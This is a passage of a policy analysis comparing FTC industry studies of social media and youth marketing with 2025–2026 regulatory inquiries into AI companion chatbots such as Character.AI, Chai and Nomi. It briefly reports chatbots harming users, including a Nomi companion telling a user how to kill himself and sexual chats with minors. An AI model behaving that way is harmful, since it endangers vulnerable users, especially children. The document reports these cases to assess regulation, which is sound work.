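The social media study is the best guide to the companion study because it also dealt with minors, personal data and products designed to hold people's attention. In December 2020 the FTC sent identical orders to Amazon (which owns the streaming service Twitch), ByteDance (which owned TikTok), Discord, Facebook (now Meta), Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. Snap, Meta and YouTube's parent Alphabet later received orders in the companion study too.

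The FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024) reports the results, which cover 2019 and 2020. Almost all the services let teenagers open accounts without restrictions. Every company that accepted teenagers collected their personal information the same way it collected adults'. About half the services had some extra protection for teenagers, most commonly limits on adult content or features. Fewer gave them stricter privacy settings by default.

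Parents had little control. Only one company said it would act if it learned that a teenager had signed up without a parent's consent. Most either refused to delete a teenager's data when a parent asked or required the request to come through the teenager's account.

A researcher could have learned some of this from test accounts and privacy policies, but the findings on younger children are more revealing. Most services banned children under 13, and most of the companies claimed that they therefore had no child users. However, several companies estimated users' ages with their own algorithms or through outside analysts, and some of these companies produced only estimates of 13 and above.

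FTC staff called this "willful blindness", since no technical obstacle prevented the companies from estimating younger ages. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya made the same point, saying "if you never look, you'll never find it." Staff suspected that the companies feared gaining "actual knowledge" of child users, which would bring duties under the federal children's privacy law.

Nobody outside the companies could have established this, because users do not see the age a company has estimated for them. The FTC's questions about age assurance in the companion order could expose the same practice at chatbot companies, since a company whose age estimator gives no age below 13 should have to describe it.

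### What companies kept, and what they lost track of

All nine companies told the FTC that they had procedures for deleting personal data, and most claimed to have written policies. When the FTC asked to see these policies, only about half of the companies that claimed to have one produced a policy specifically about keeping and deleting data. The others sent documents such as general privacy policies and guidelines for law enforcement, and FTC staff inferred that these companies had no real policy. If the FTC had relied on a questionnaire alone, it would have recorded that most companies had one.

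The companies' practices for keeping and deleting data were often weak. Some kept data for as long as they had a business purpose for it, which could mean forever. When users asked for deletion, some removed identifying details and kept the rest. Most did not delete abandoned accounts.

Some of the companies also struggled to say what they had collected. The companies tracked between 5 and 135 measures of user activity on each service, with an average of 28, and recorded "user attributes" such as a person's language or interests. Some could list these attributes easily, while others sent spreadsheets with thousands of entries or could give only broad categories. Companies that bought data from outsiders had the most trouble.

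No company gave the FTC a complete list of the outside parties it shared personal information with, and some claimed that producing one was impossible. When the FTC asked for clarification, several companies repeated their earlier answers or refused to respond.

Chatbot companies may find such questions even harder to answer. The FTC has asked them about inferences drawn from users' data, and months of intimate conversation could support a huge number of inferences. A social media company can list the interests it infers, such as "divorce support", but a language model may respond to signs of a divorce without anyone having recorded the inference.

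### Algorithms that nobody could fully explain

Most of the social media companies used automated systems to choose what people saw, and these generally favoured content likely to keep people engaged. A few services said they also considered "quality", but FTC staff could not tell how they defined it or how much it counted.

Most companies said they tested their systems regularly, but they had no common standard for how often to test or what to look for. Some employed ethicists and social scientists to oversee the systems, but it was unclear whether the engineers had to follow their advice. At least one company reported no testing, ethics or compliance programme for its algorithms. Most did not report hiring outside auditors.

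Some companies told the FTC that they had difficulty explaining how their models weighed different factors. Another company admitted something it probably would not have said publicly by choice, that the industry had "ignored and/or underinvested in the potential impact of algorithmic decisions" on users.

The FTC did not study how social media affected children and teenagers. Its staff relied on published research and a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General when discussing mental health. So after 45 months, the agency could describe how companies treated teenagers, but had no new evidence on whether the services harmed them. The companion order is better in this respect because it requires companies to provide their own research on negative impacts.

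### Four years is a long time

By the time the FTC published the social media study, its newest data was almost four years old and its oldest was nearly six. Twitter had changed owners and become X, and Meta had launched a rival, Threads. TikTok had grown from 100 million monthly users in the United States to 150 million. Apple had begun requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other apps and websites.

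Some of the practices had also changed. One company told the FTC that it had started deleting accounts after two years of inactivity, and a few services had introduced chronological feeds as an alternative to algorithmic ones. Regulators in the United States and Europe had taken action against several of the companies, which led them to change their privacy practices. The study period also included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people used social media more than usual.

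FTC staff wrote many of the findings in the past tense but warned that this did not mean a company had stopped the practice described. A parent who read in September 2024 that services "treated" teenagers like adults could not tell whether they still did.

The study was still useful because the companies' business model had changed less than their products. Most still made most of their money from advertising, so FTC staff expected them to keep collecting data. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, welcomed the "much-needed light" the study shed on the industry (Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*).

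Companion companies may not be as stable over the course of a study. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while the FTC was still conducting its study. Products can also change. The social media study covered a period that ended almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the FTC didn't publish it until almost two years after the release. A companion study with a similar delay could miss a change of that size.

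Part of the delay was probably the companies' fault. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, complained in the preface to the FTC's social media report that many had given "limited, incomplete, or unhelpful responses". He wrote that the FTC eventually got enough information because it could threaten to take them to court. The social media order was also long, with at least 52 specifications. The companion order has 23, which is one reason to hope the companion study will be faster, although many of its specifications have several parts.

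### Which company did it?

At least one of the nine social media companies recorded people's keystrokes inside its app, which it said helped to detect fraud and security incidents. The FTC did not name the company.

Because of the confidentiality rules in the FTC Act, staff reported the companies' answers only in anonymous and aggregated form. They identified the nine recipients and described their businesses from public sources, but in almost all the findings they wrote that "most", "some", "a few" or "at least one" of the companies did a particular thing.

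These words give readers only a rough idea of how common a practice was. "Some" of nine companies could mean two or six. FTC staff also switched between counting companies and counting services, and Facebook alone ran four services.

Because the findings were anonymous, careful companies also got no credit. A few told the FTC that they gave Americans the same privacy protections European law required them to give Europeans. Someone who cared about privacy might have switched to one of those services, but the study did not identify them.

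The FTC has made exceptions to keeping companies anonymous. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the data broker study praised Acxiom by name for letting people see and correct information about themselves and opt out. Acxiom offered this to the public, so naming it presumably revealed no secrets. The FTC could also name chatbot companies when it describes features anyone can see, such as parental controls, and keep the companies anonymous when it discusses rejected safeguards or revenue.

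Australia's eSafety Commissioner went much further and named all four companion companies, though it withheld some details of their answers. A regulator can therefore name companies without publishing everything they submit.

The best argument for the American approach is that companies may be more candid if nobody can connect an embarrassing answer to them. This matters more for the FTC than for eSafety, which did not ask how much money companies made from teenagers. But the confidentiality rules protected the social media companies, and Levine still accused many of them of writing self-serving answers that avoided key information, so anonymity does not seem to have helped the FTC get much cooperation.

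### A fight over unfinished findings

On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office, the FTC published the results of two studies. One examined large cloud computing companies' investments in AI developers (FTC, 2025). The agency had sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic a year earlier. Its staff found that the deals gave some investors a share of the developers' revenue and required developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The full contracts were private, so outsiders could not have compared their terms.

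The other study, which was unfinished, concerned "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses personal data to decide what price or discount to show someone. In July 2024, the FTC voted unanimously to question eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice to other businesses. Less than six months later, it released "research summaries" based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey.

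FTC staff had learned that some pricing tools could recommend new prices every minute, and that others could draw conclusions about shoppers from how they moved the mouse. A shopper who sees a price on a website cannot know whether such data influenced it. In a post about the findings, the FTC stressed the wide range of data that the tools' suppliers could use.

But many of the examples were hypothetical. In one, a shop showed more expensive baby thermometers to someone it had identified as a new parent. In another, a betting website detected that a visitor was about to leave and displayed a pop-up encouraging a bet. FTC staff described what the tools could do, but did not show that any business had used them in these ways. They also blacked out the details of the company documents they cited, so readers could not check how closely the examples matched real products.

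The commissioners voted three to two to release the summaries, with the Democrats in favour and the Republicans against, according to the law firm McCarter & English. FTC staff (2025) argued in them that the technology was changing quickly and that the public should not have to wait for a final report. They also wanted other researchers to respond to the early findings. They compared the summaries to the drafts that academics share before formal publication, and noted that the FTC had recently published an interim report on companies that manage prescription drug benefits. They said that the work was incomplete and that they were not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

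Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, supported the study but objected to the release. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that interim reports were already unusual and that publishing "initial observations" was unprecedented. Unlike an academic who shares a draft, the FTC has forced companies to hand over the data. He thought that hypothetical examples could damage trust in 6(b) studies, and that companies might cooperate less if they feared the FTC would publish damaging information before they had given all their evidence.

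Ferguson's dissent, which Holyoak joined, also accused the majority of rushing to meet a "nakedly political deadline". In a separate statement that month, Holyoak (2025) criticised Khan for spending the previous week giving "exit interviews" to the media.

Ferguson was right about the hypothetical examples, which told the public little about what businesses were doing. The argument about cooperation is weaker, since the summaries did not link any finding to a particular company. Both sides had a point about timing, because the outgoing majority clearly wanted to publish before it lost power but also had good reason to think its successors would not share its enthusiasm.

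The FTC invited public comment on surveillance pricing when it released the summaries. Ferguson became chairman on 20 January, and Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers' surveillance pricing* (2025) reported that he ended the comment period within a week of its opening. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that this was more than two months early, and that Ferguson had said when the study began that consumers might well see personalised pricing as unfair or even manipulative.

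The FTC Act allows the agency to publish information from its studies "from time to time" if this is in the public interest, but does not specify when to publish or how much evidence to gather first. A majority of the commissioners decides both. In January 2025, three commissioners thought that six months of work and documents from six of the eight companies were enough to publish summaries. If the vote had come a few weeks later, the agency would probably not have published them.

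Ferguson now leads the FTC, which will decide when to publish the companion study. Under the 2025 majority's approach, the FTC might have released its first findings in March 2026, the same month as Australia. Ferguson's dissent suggests that the public will have to wait for a complete report, though he also worries about publishing one after the industry has changed.

FTC staff could publish some findings early without repeating the mistakes of the pricing summaries. For example, once all seven companies had answered the questions about age assurance, staff could report how many relied on users to state their own age. This finding would be based on complete answers, and parents could use it while the FTC worked on the rest.

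## Did earlier studies change how companies market to children?

Some companies changed their marketing after FTC studies, but the studies were probably not the main reason. The agency has repeated its studies of food, alcohol and violent entertainment marketing that reaches children. Repeated studies let readers compare what companies did before and after the first report, which is impossible with a one-off study such as the one on social media.

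The largest improvement was in the sale of video games. In 2000, shops sold games rated for people aged 17 and over to 85% of the younger teenagers the FTC sent to buy them. By 2009, that share had fallen to 20%. The share who could buy CDs with explicit lyrics fell much less, even though the FTC tested those sales just as often.

### Food: less spending and a little less sugar

At Congress's request, the FTC ordered 44 food and drink companies to report how much they spent in 2006 on marketing to people aged 2 to 17. The FTC's *Marketing Food to Children and Adolescents* (2008) put the total at $1.6 billion. In August 2010 the agency sent a second order to 48 companies, including most of the original 44. The total for 2009 was $1.79 billion, according to the FTC's *A Review of Food Marketing to Children and Adolescents* (2012).

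Spending fell 19.5% after inflation between 2006 and 2009, though it seems to have risen by about a tenth if the 2009 total is compared with the first study's $1.6 billion for 2006. Some fast-food chains had left the toys in their children's meals out of their 2006 figures because they said the toys paid for themselves through extra sales. To treat all the chains alike, the FTC excluded their spending on toys and other free gifts from the $1.6 billion, and estimated separately that the toys had cost more than $360 million. For the second study, the chains reported their actual spending in both years, which raised the 2006 total to $2.09 billion, the figure used to calculate the 19.5% fall.

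Powell and colleagues (2013) evaluated the two studies independently. They traced 38.7% of the drop in spending to restaurants selling fewer children's meals with toys and paying less for each toy, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Food Marketing Expenditures Aimed at Youth* (2013). Restaurants sold about 1 billion of these meals in 2009, down from 1.2 billion in 2006. The drop in spending therefore overstates companies' restraint.

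For the second study, the FTC also ordered companies to report the nutritional content of the products they had marketed to young people in both years. It weighted each product by its marketing budget, so a cereal with a $20 million campaign counted 20 times as much as one with a $1 million campaign. Products marketed to children, excluding those from restaurants, averaged 13.1 grams of sugar per serving in 2009, down from 15.6. Calories fell from 133 to 126 and sodium from 186 to 172 milligrams.

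In 2006, companies spent $74 million marketing to children breakfast cereals that had at least 13 grams of sugar per serving. In 2009, they spent less than $3 million. Several manufacturers had publicly promised not to market cereals with more than 12 grams to children, and the industry shifted its marketing to cereals at or just under that limit. The share of children's cereal marketing that went to cereals with 11 or 12 grams rose from 40% to 63%, and the average sugar content fell by only 0.9 grams per serving.

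### The same companies, with and without a pledge

The manufacturers made these promises through the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, which the Council of Better Business Bureaus launched in late 2006. In the early years, members' pledges covered television but not packaging or shop displays, while the FTC asked about all three. If being studied had been enough to change companies' behaviour, the foods they promoted on packaging should have improved about as much as those they advertised on television.

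Sugar, sodium and calories fell in both groups of foods, but fell further in those advertised on television. Whole grain rose slightly in the television group and fell slightly in the other. The differences were modest, but they suggest the pledge had an effect of its own.

Restaurants provide a stronger comparison because five fast-food chains reported on their television advertising for both years. The meals they sold specifically for children improved, with 169 fewer calories and 298 milligrams less sodium on average. But the ordinary meals they advertised to children got worse, gaining 88 calories and 234 milligrams of sodium.

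Most of this difference corresponded to whether a company belonged to the initiative. Members used nearly all their child-directed television advertising to promote children's meals, while non-members promoted items such as pizza and pasta. Non-members also increased their spending much faster, so children's meals fell from 65% of the chains' child-directed television advertising to 47%. The FTC had ordered both members and non-members to report their marketing.

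Children's diets did not always improve when companies spent less on marketing to them. Children ate slightly more cereal in 2009 than in 2006, although companies had cut spending on marketing it to them. Young people also drank slightly more fizzy drinks over those years despite a large fall in marketing spending, but their consumption dropped sharply over the decade as a whole.

### Alcohol: a stricter rule about audiences

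In 1999 the alcohol industry's voluntary codes let companies advertise wherever just over half the audience was 21 or older, the legal drinking age. The FTC sent section 6 orders to eight companies that year. Its report, *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry*, urged the industry to raise the 50% standard and let outsiders review complaints. Some companies already had stricter limits.

The FTC assessed the industry's response in 2003 and then ordered twelve companies to supply data for its report *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2008). By then the standard required at least 70% of an advertisement's audience to be 21 or older. In the first half of 2006, 92% of alcohol advertisements met it, according to Next TV's *FTC Report Gives Alcohol Advertisers Good Grade*. Those that missed it mostly had small audiences, so advertisements that met the standard accounted for 97% of the times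 someone saw or heard an alcohol advertisement.

For a fourth report, in 2014, the FTC ordered 14 companies to provide the same sort of data for the first half of 2011. Next TV's *FTC Report Gives Props To Alcohol Marketing Self Regulation* reports that 93.1% of advertisements met the standard and that the share of exposures was again 97%. Compliance had therefore barely changed in five years. The main change was the earlier increase in the standard from 50% to 70%. In mid-2011 the industry raised it again, to 71.6% for new advertising.

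This is the best example of an industry doing what the FTC asked. In 2008 the agency credited the companies with "good-faith efforts" to respond to its recommendations. But a high compliance rate does not mean that few under-age viewers see the advertisements, because a company that followed the 70% rule perfectly could still reach 3 million of them in an audience of 10 million.

Compliance also depends on whom the ratings services count. Radio ratings used to cover only listeners aged 12 and over but later included children as young as 6, according to the Benton Foundation's *Alcohol advertising, ad placement, and self-regulation*. For example, a station with 1,000 listeners aged 12 or over, 710 of them at least 21, would pass with an adult share of 71%. If it also had 50 listeners aged 6 to 11, counting them would lower the adult share to about 68%, and the station would fail.

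### Films, music and games: what companies wrote down

In June 1999, after the school shootings at Columbine, President Clinton asked for a study of how entertainment companies marketed violent products to children. The FTC planned to question more than nine companies, so it first had to invite public comments on its questions. The agency cited section 6 in its request but thanked the companies for their "cooperation and willingness to provide materials", which suggests that they volunteered their documents. For its last report in the series, in 2009, the agency reviewed marketing plans from nine companies and did not mention orders when describing its sources.

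The first study embarrassed the industry even though the FTC did not compel companies to provide information. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000) concluded that film, music and game companies routinely targeted children under 17 with advertising for products that the companies' own ratings marked as unsuitable. Nine years later, the FTC's chairman recalled that some of the companies' own executives had been surprised (Leibowitz, *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report*).

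The FTC published six more reports. In *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), it found no explicit targeting of under-17s in the studios' marketing plans for six violent R-rated films, which under-17s can see in a cinema only with an adult. But it also found that 15 of the 20 highest-earning violent R-rated films of 2008 had advertisements on websites that were very popular with children or teenagers. Some studios had promised to avoid media where more than 35% of the audience was under 17, yet advertisements for several R-rated films ran during television programmes above that level.

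Studios may have stopped targeting teenagers but still reached them by accident, or they may have learned not to write such plans down. The marketing plans alone cannot show which. Chatbot companies have also had time to learn that regulators may read their internal documents, so a lack of incriminating emails would be weak evidence that they had behaved well.

Studios openly marketed PG-13 films to younger children, although the rating warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. In 2000 the FTC found that studios had marketed 9 of 20 violent PG-13 films to children aged 11 or younger. In 2009 it found that they had marketed all six films it examined to children under 13. One studio tested its advertisements on boys aged 7 to 12 and found that 80% definitely wanted to see the film, but that many parents objected to the violence. It proposed making advertisements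 with more humour and less intense action so that parents would think the film was safe.

Nine years of FTC criticism had made little visible difference. The Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade body, had no firm rule against advertising PG-13 films on children's television. When a watchdog referred 15 cases to the association, it decided that 14 were appropriate.

### Sending teenagers into shops

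The FTC also collected data that companies could not edit. A contractor it hired recruited 13- to 16-year-olds to go into shops and cinemas without their parents and try to buy products meant for older people. In 2009 they made 1,250 attempts, 250 for each type of product. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Product | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
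| Cinema tickets for R-rated films | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 |
| Unrated versions of R-rated films on DVD | – | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 |
| CDs with explicit lyrics | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 |
| Games rated M (17 and over) | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 |

Until 2008, the teenagers went to the nearest shop or cinema. That year, the FTC's contractor began sending them to the big chains, roughly in proportion to each chain's market share. Some of the improvement between 2006 and 2008 may therefore come from testing different shops rather than from shops becoming stricter. Even so, the rate at which shops sold M-rated games to the teenagers had already halved by 2006, while the rate for explicit CDs had fallen by only nine percentage points.

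Many of the same chains sold games as well as CDs and DVDs. In 2009 Target sold M-rated games to 11% of the teenagers who tried to buy them, but explicit CDs to 82% and unrated DVDs to 80%. Best Buy sold the games to 26%, and the CDs and DVDs to 72% each. The samples were small (28 attempts to buy games at Target, for example), but the gaps are too large to dismiss.

These chains had received the same FTC criticism, so something else must explain why they treated games differently. All the major game retailers had a stated policy against selling M-rated games to under-17s, and nearly all had tills that prompted staff to ask for identification. Most also belonged to a council that sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year. By contrast, the label on explicit CDs did not specify a minimum age, and only three of the seven major music chains had any age policy, though one of the other four,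 Wal-Mart, did not sell explicit CDs.

DVD sales fit this pattern fairly well. Wal-Mart and Blockbuster, which had policies on selling R-rated DVDs, sold them to 35% and 40% of the teenagers. Target and Barnes & Noble, which had none, sold them to 65% and 79%. But Kmart had a policy and still sold them to 58%, so a policy may achieve little without good enforcement.

The FTC could also name the shops because its own teenage shoppers had collected the evidence. Parents could read that Toys "R" Us had sold M-rated games to 44% of these shoppers, compared with 9% at GameStop. A regulator that used test accounts to pose as 14-year-olds on AI companions could publish equally direct comparisons.

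### Would companies have changed anyway?

In all three areas, companies had other reasons to change. The food industry launched its advertising initiative in 2006, before the FTC published its first food report in July 2008. Video game makers already had a rule against aiming advertisements at children below a game's age rating when the FTC began its study, according to the FTC's testimony on its 2000 findings. The first reports therefore cannot have caused the initiative or the rule. The FTC may still have influenced the food industry earlier, through a workshop on food marketing and childhood obesity that it and the health department held in 2005.

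Politicians were also threatening new laws. Two days before the 2000 hearing on violent entertainment, Beliefnet's *Entertainment Industry Accused of Marketing Violent Fare to Youth* (2000) reported that Congress might create a compulsory rating system or give the FTC more power. Internet Scout's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* notes that Vice-President Gore, then running for president, said he would seek new regulations if the industry did not adopt the FTC report's recommendations within six months. The film studios presented a twelve-point plan to a Senate committee the same month. Because the report had prompted much of this pressure, it may be impossible to tell whether the studios were responding to the FTC's evidence or to the threat of a law.

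Something similar happened with food. In April 2011 a group of government agencies published draft voluntary nutrition standards for foods marketed to children. Three months later the industry's initiative announced its own uniform criteria, due to take effect at the end of 2013. Powell and colleagues report that, after heavy lobbying, Congress told the FTC in 2012 to do a cost-benefit analysis before the government standards could go ahead, and that the standards were still not final the following year.

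The recession, which lasted from December 2007 to June 2009, might explain some of the fall in food marketing, though the FTC thought it had made no measurable difference. Spending on all advertising in media such as television and print fell from $149 billion in 2006 to $125 billion in 2009, but food and drink companies increased theirs from $7.2 billion to almost $7.9 billion. This is a fair argument about advertising budgets but not about the toys, since fewer children were visiting fast-food restaurants, perhaps because their parents had less money.

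Companies were also moving online, and their spending on websites, mobile advertising and other new media aimed at young people rose by half, to $122.5 million. Online advertising was far cheaper, so the 19.5% fall in total spending could overstate any fall in the number of advertisements that young people saw.

The FTC cited independent figures from the Rudd Center for Food Policy and Obesity, then at Yale. Between 2004 and 2010, the number of food advertisements that the average child saw on television fell by only 4%, from 5,099 a year to 4,883. For teenagers, it rose by 23%, from 4,829 to 5,919. The years don't exactly match the FTC's, but the figures suggest that lower spending did little to protect children from food advertising.

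### Did the studies help companies avoid regulation?

Some critics think the studies helped companies more than they helped children. When the first food report came out, the nutritionist Marion Nestle wrote in *The FTC number* (2008) that nobody she knew believed the $1.6 billion figure, and that she was sure companies had given the lowest number they could. She also mocked recommendations that began with words such as "encourage" and "consider". She was right that the headline figure was low, although the FTC had openly left out the toys and given an estimate for them.

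The industry's reaction gave critics more reason to worry. Just Food's *FTC report gives industry food for thought* predicted that supporters of voluntary action would feel vindicated, and described any threat of regulation as "extremely veiled". The Prevention Institute, a public health group, warned after the second report that digital marketing could let companies bypass parents and talk to children.

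The alcohol and video game industries both used the FTC's reports to praise their own self-regulation. The 2008 alcohol report recommended self-regulation over government rules, according to Youth Today's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2008). DISCUS, the trade body for spirits companies, said the 2014 report showed that the industry was "a leader in self-regulation". The ESRB (2009), which rates video games, called its own system "an exemplary model" in its response to the last entertainment report.

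That report also played a part in a 2011 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a California law banning the sale of violent video games to minors. The court's archive of material cited in the case includes the FTC's finding that shops refused to sell M-rated games to 80% of its undercover shoppers. The improvement in voluntary enforcement made it harder to argue that the state needed a ban.

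The critics' case is strongest for food. Companies kept control of the rules and often chose ones that were easy to meet. For example, every cereal advertised to children in 2009 already met the part of the industry's 2011 criteria that encouraged healthy ingredients, even though 86% of cereal marketing to children was for products made mostly from refined grain. The case is weaker for films and games because the First Amendment limits what the government can do about them. The FTC gave this as its reason for supporting voluntary rules, and the alternative may have been no rules.

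### What the successful cases had in common

Repetition, a public standard, and a measure that companies did not control seem to have mattered, but few of the cases had all three.

| Marketing or sales practice | FTC measurements | Was there a clear public standard? | Who produced the key evidence? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling M-rated games to under-17s | 6 | Yes, with audits | FTC's undercover shoppers | Success rate fell from 85% to 20% |
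| Selling explicit CDs to under-17s | 6 | No common age limit | FTC's undercover shoppers | Fell from 85% to 72% |
| Marketing the sweetest cereals to children | 2 | Yes, some companies promised a 12-gram limit | Companies | Spending fell from $74 million to under $3 million |
| Advertising alcohol to young audiences | 4 reports | Yes | Companies, using audience ratings | Required adult share rose from 50% to 70% |
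| Marketing PG-13 films to under-13s | 7 reports | No | Companies and FTC monitoring | No clear improvement |

Having a public standard seems to have mattered most. Of the five practices, only the three that changed most had one. The standard gave companies a definite target and let the FTC say whether they had met it. But companies tended to do only what the standard required, as with the 12-gram sugar limit for cereals, so a badly chosen standard could lead them to improve the wrong thing.

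Repeated scrutiny was not enough without a standard. The FTC criticised the marketing of PG-13 films for nine years and tested music shops six times, with little lasting effect. Repeating the tests was still useful, because a single test in 2008 would have made music shops look much stricter than they turned out to be a year later.

Cereal makers changed their marketing while reporting on themselves, so independent measurement was not necessary for change either. Its main advantage is that it gives outsiders more reason to believe the results. If an AI companion company promised to refer suicidal teenagers to a crisis line, a regulator could ask every year how often it did so and use test accounts to check the answer.

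## Have the orders changed companion products?

Companies have added many protections for children since late 2024, but there is little sign that the FTC's orders caused them. The evidence that Australia's transparency notices led to changes is somewhat stronger, because three of the four companies told eSafety about improvements. The fourth, Chub AI, left Australia before it received its notice. Character.AI, the only service to face both inquiries, stopped open-ended chat for minors and went bankrupt a year later.

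### Two crowded years

| Date | Pressure on companies | Changes by companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death | Character.AI adds measures against sexual chats with minors |
| August 2025 | Reuters exposes Meta's chatbot rules; Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI; 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
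| September 2025 | FTC approves its study (10th) | OpenAI announces (2nd) and releases (29th) parental controls, and announces age prediction (16th) |
| October 2025 | California's companion law signed (13th); eSafety sends its notices (16th) | Chub AI blocks Australia (1st); Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for minors (29th) |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Ofcom investigates X over Grok | OpenAI starts using age prediction; Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters; X restricts Grok's image editing |
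| March 2026 | New Australian industry codes take effect (9th); eSafety publishes its findings (24th) | Chai no longer offers free access in Australia (by the 8th) |
| October 2026 | 46 states and territories are investigating Character.AI | Character.AI files for bankruptcy (12th) |

So much happened at once that the dates rarely show which event caused a product change, though they sometimes rule one out. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raine family sued and eight days before the FTC's commissioners voted on the orders. The orders therefore cannot have caused the decision to build the controls, although OpenAI could have guessed that a study was coming, because Holyoak had been calling for one since April.

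OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages six days after the vote, and the plan matches the FTC's questions about age assurance. But six days is very little time to devise such a system, and the announcement came on the day that Raine's father testified to the Senate.

Meta's first restrictions also preceded the FTC's orders and came about two weeks after the Reuters investigation. In January 2026, four months after the orders, Meta decided to pause teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. The FTC, the lawsuits and the bad publicity may each have influenced that decision.

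X's restrictions on Grok followed a similar pattern. X announced them after Ofcom opened its investigation but before Ofcom sent its binding information requests.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it would limit their chats, first to two hours a day and then to less, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company also promised to check ages with its own model combined with outside tools such as Persona.

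The timing fits both inquiries. The FTC had given companies 45 days to answer, so Character.AI's sworn report was due around the time of the announcement, unless FTC staff had granted an extension. The Australian notice had arrived only 13 days earlier. That seems too short to plan such a large change, so the notice is unlikely to have prompted it.

The change partly matches the regulators' questions, since both asked how the company checked ages and protected minors from sexual content. But neither asked it to remove its main feature for teenagers, and the company could have made a much smaller change if it only wanted to give better answers.

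Character.AI said its ban on children talking to its chatbots followed feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin, so the orders may have contributed. However, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) points to growing pressure from lawmakers and to the lawsuits. US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors a day before the announcement. The company had also responded to a lawsuit before, introducing its 2024 measures against sexual chats with minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

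The ban also applied in countries that had not sent orders, and it may have reached Australia late. An eSafety guide to the app says that under-18s lost open-ended chat on 25 November 2025, but eSafety's findings say that the company withdrew the feature from Australian children in early 2026. If the later date is right, Australian children kept access longer than American children did, even though Australia had just sent a notice.

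The lawsuits were probably the main cause of the ban, because they could have led to large damages, whereas the two inquiries mostly risked embarrassing the company. The regulators' questions may still have contributed, because executives who must explain under oath how they protect teenagers have a good reason to improve those protections first.

Removing a companion can also be risky. Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that some young people might harm themselves when they lost access, and asked the state to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. The falling daily limit also gave users a few weeks to adjust.

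The ban did not remove children from the service. In October 2026 KQED reported that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children. Some of these children may only have been making videos and stories, so the figure does not show that the ban failed. To find out whether it did, a regulator could ask how many accounts the age checks had moved out of open-ended chat, and how many of those users had regained access.

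### What changed at Chai and Nomi

The eSafety Commissioner published a list of improvements that the companies "had made, or intended to make" since receiving their notices. Some of these were therefore only plans, and eSafety did not test any of them.

Character.AI reported introducing age assurance for Australian users in early 2026. Nomi also listed age assurance, along with better detection of child sexual abuse material and self-harm material. Chai reported upgrades to its user complaint system and a new way to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm or child sexual exploitation.

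Chai's biggest change was to stop offering free access in Australia. People could still download the app, but they had to subscribe before they could chat with a companion. The paywall probably keeps out many children who would have tried the app out of curiosity, but it is not an age check, since a 15-year-old may be able to use a parent's card.

Chai may have ended free access because of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material rather than the notice. It told eSafety that free access had ended "as of March 8th, 2026", one day before most of the codes took effect. The codes require services to take steps to protect children from material such as pornography, and a company that breaks them can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per breach. The notice only required Chai to answer questions, including how it kept children away from adult features.

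The notice and the codes both applied only in Australia, so Chai's announcement of the change for Australia doesn't show which of them caused it. eSafety's findings include no explanation from Chai. The codes are the more likely cause because they created a deadline and a duty to act. But the wording "as of" could mean that Chai made the change before 8 March.

The evidence is stronger that the notice led to a smaller change at Nomi. Some time after September 2025, Nomi gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject child sexual exploitation and the encouragement of self-harm. eSafety had asked specifically how Nomi prevented its models from producing such material, and Nomi described the instruction in its reply.

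Bad publicity is a less convincing explanation for Nomi's change. The news report that a Nomi chatbot had told a user how to kill himself was already public when Meador cited it in September, and Nomi added the instruction only later. The codes are a more plausible alternative because they also cover self-harm material. Nomi appears to have applied the instruction worldwide, but this is weak evidence that the notice didn't prompt it, since a company with seven staff would have little reason to maintain a less safe version for users in other countries.

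The instruction was also very easy to add. A language model may not follow a hidden instruction reliably, especially in a long conversation, and not all of Nomi's models had output filters to catch failures. Nobody outside the company has shown that the instruction made its companions safer.

Character.AI and Chai reported some of their changes when eSafety consulted them again before publication. A company that knows it will soon be named in a critical report has a strong incentive to have improvements to show. The FTC's companion study will probably put less of this pressure on companies, because the agency usually doesn't disclose which company gave which answer.

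### Chub AI leaves Australia

Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, before eSafety sent its notice on 16 October, so the formal demand cannot have caused the block. Anyone who compared the service before and after the inquiry could easily conclude that it did.

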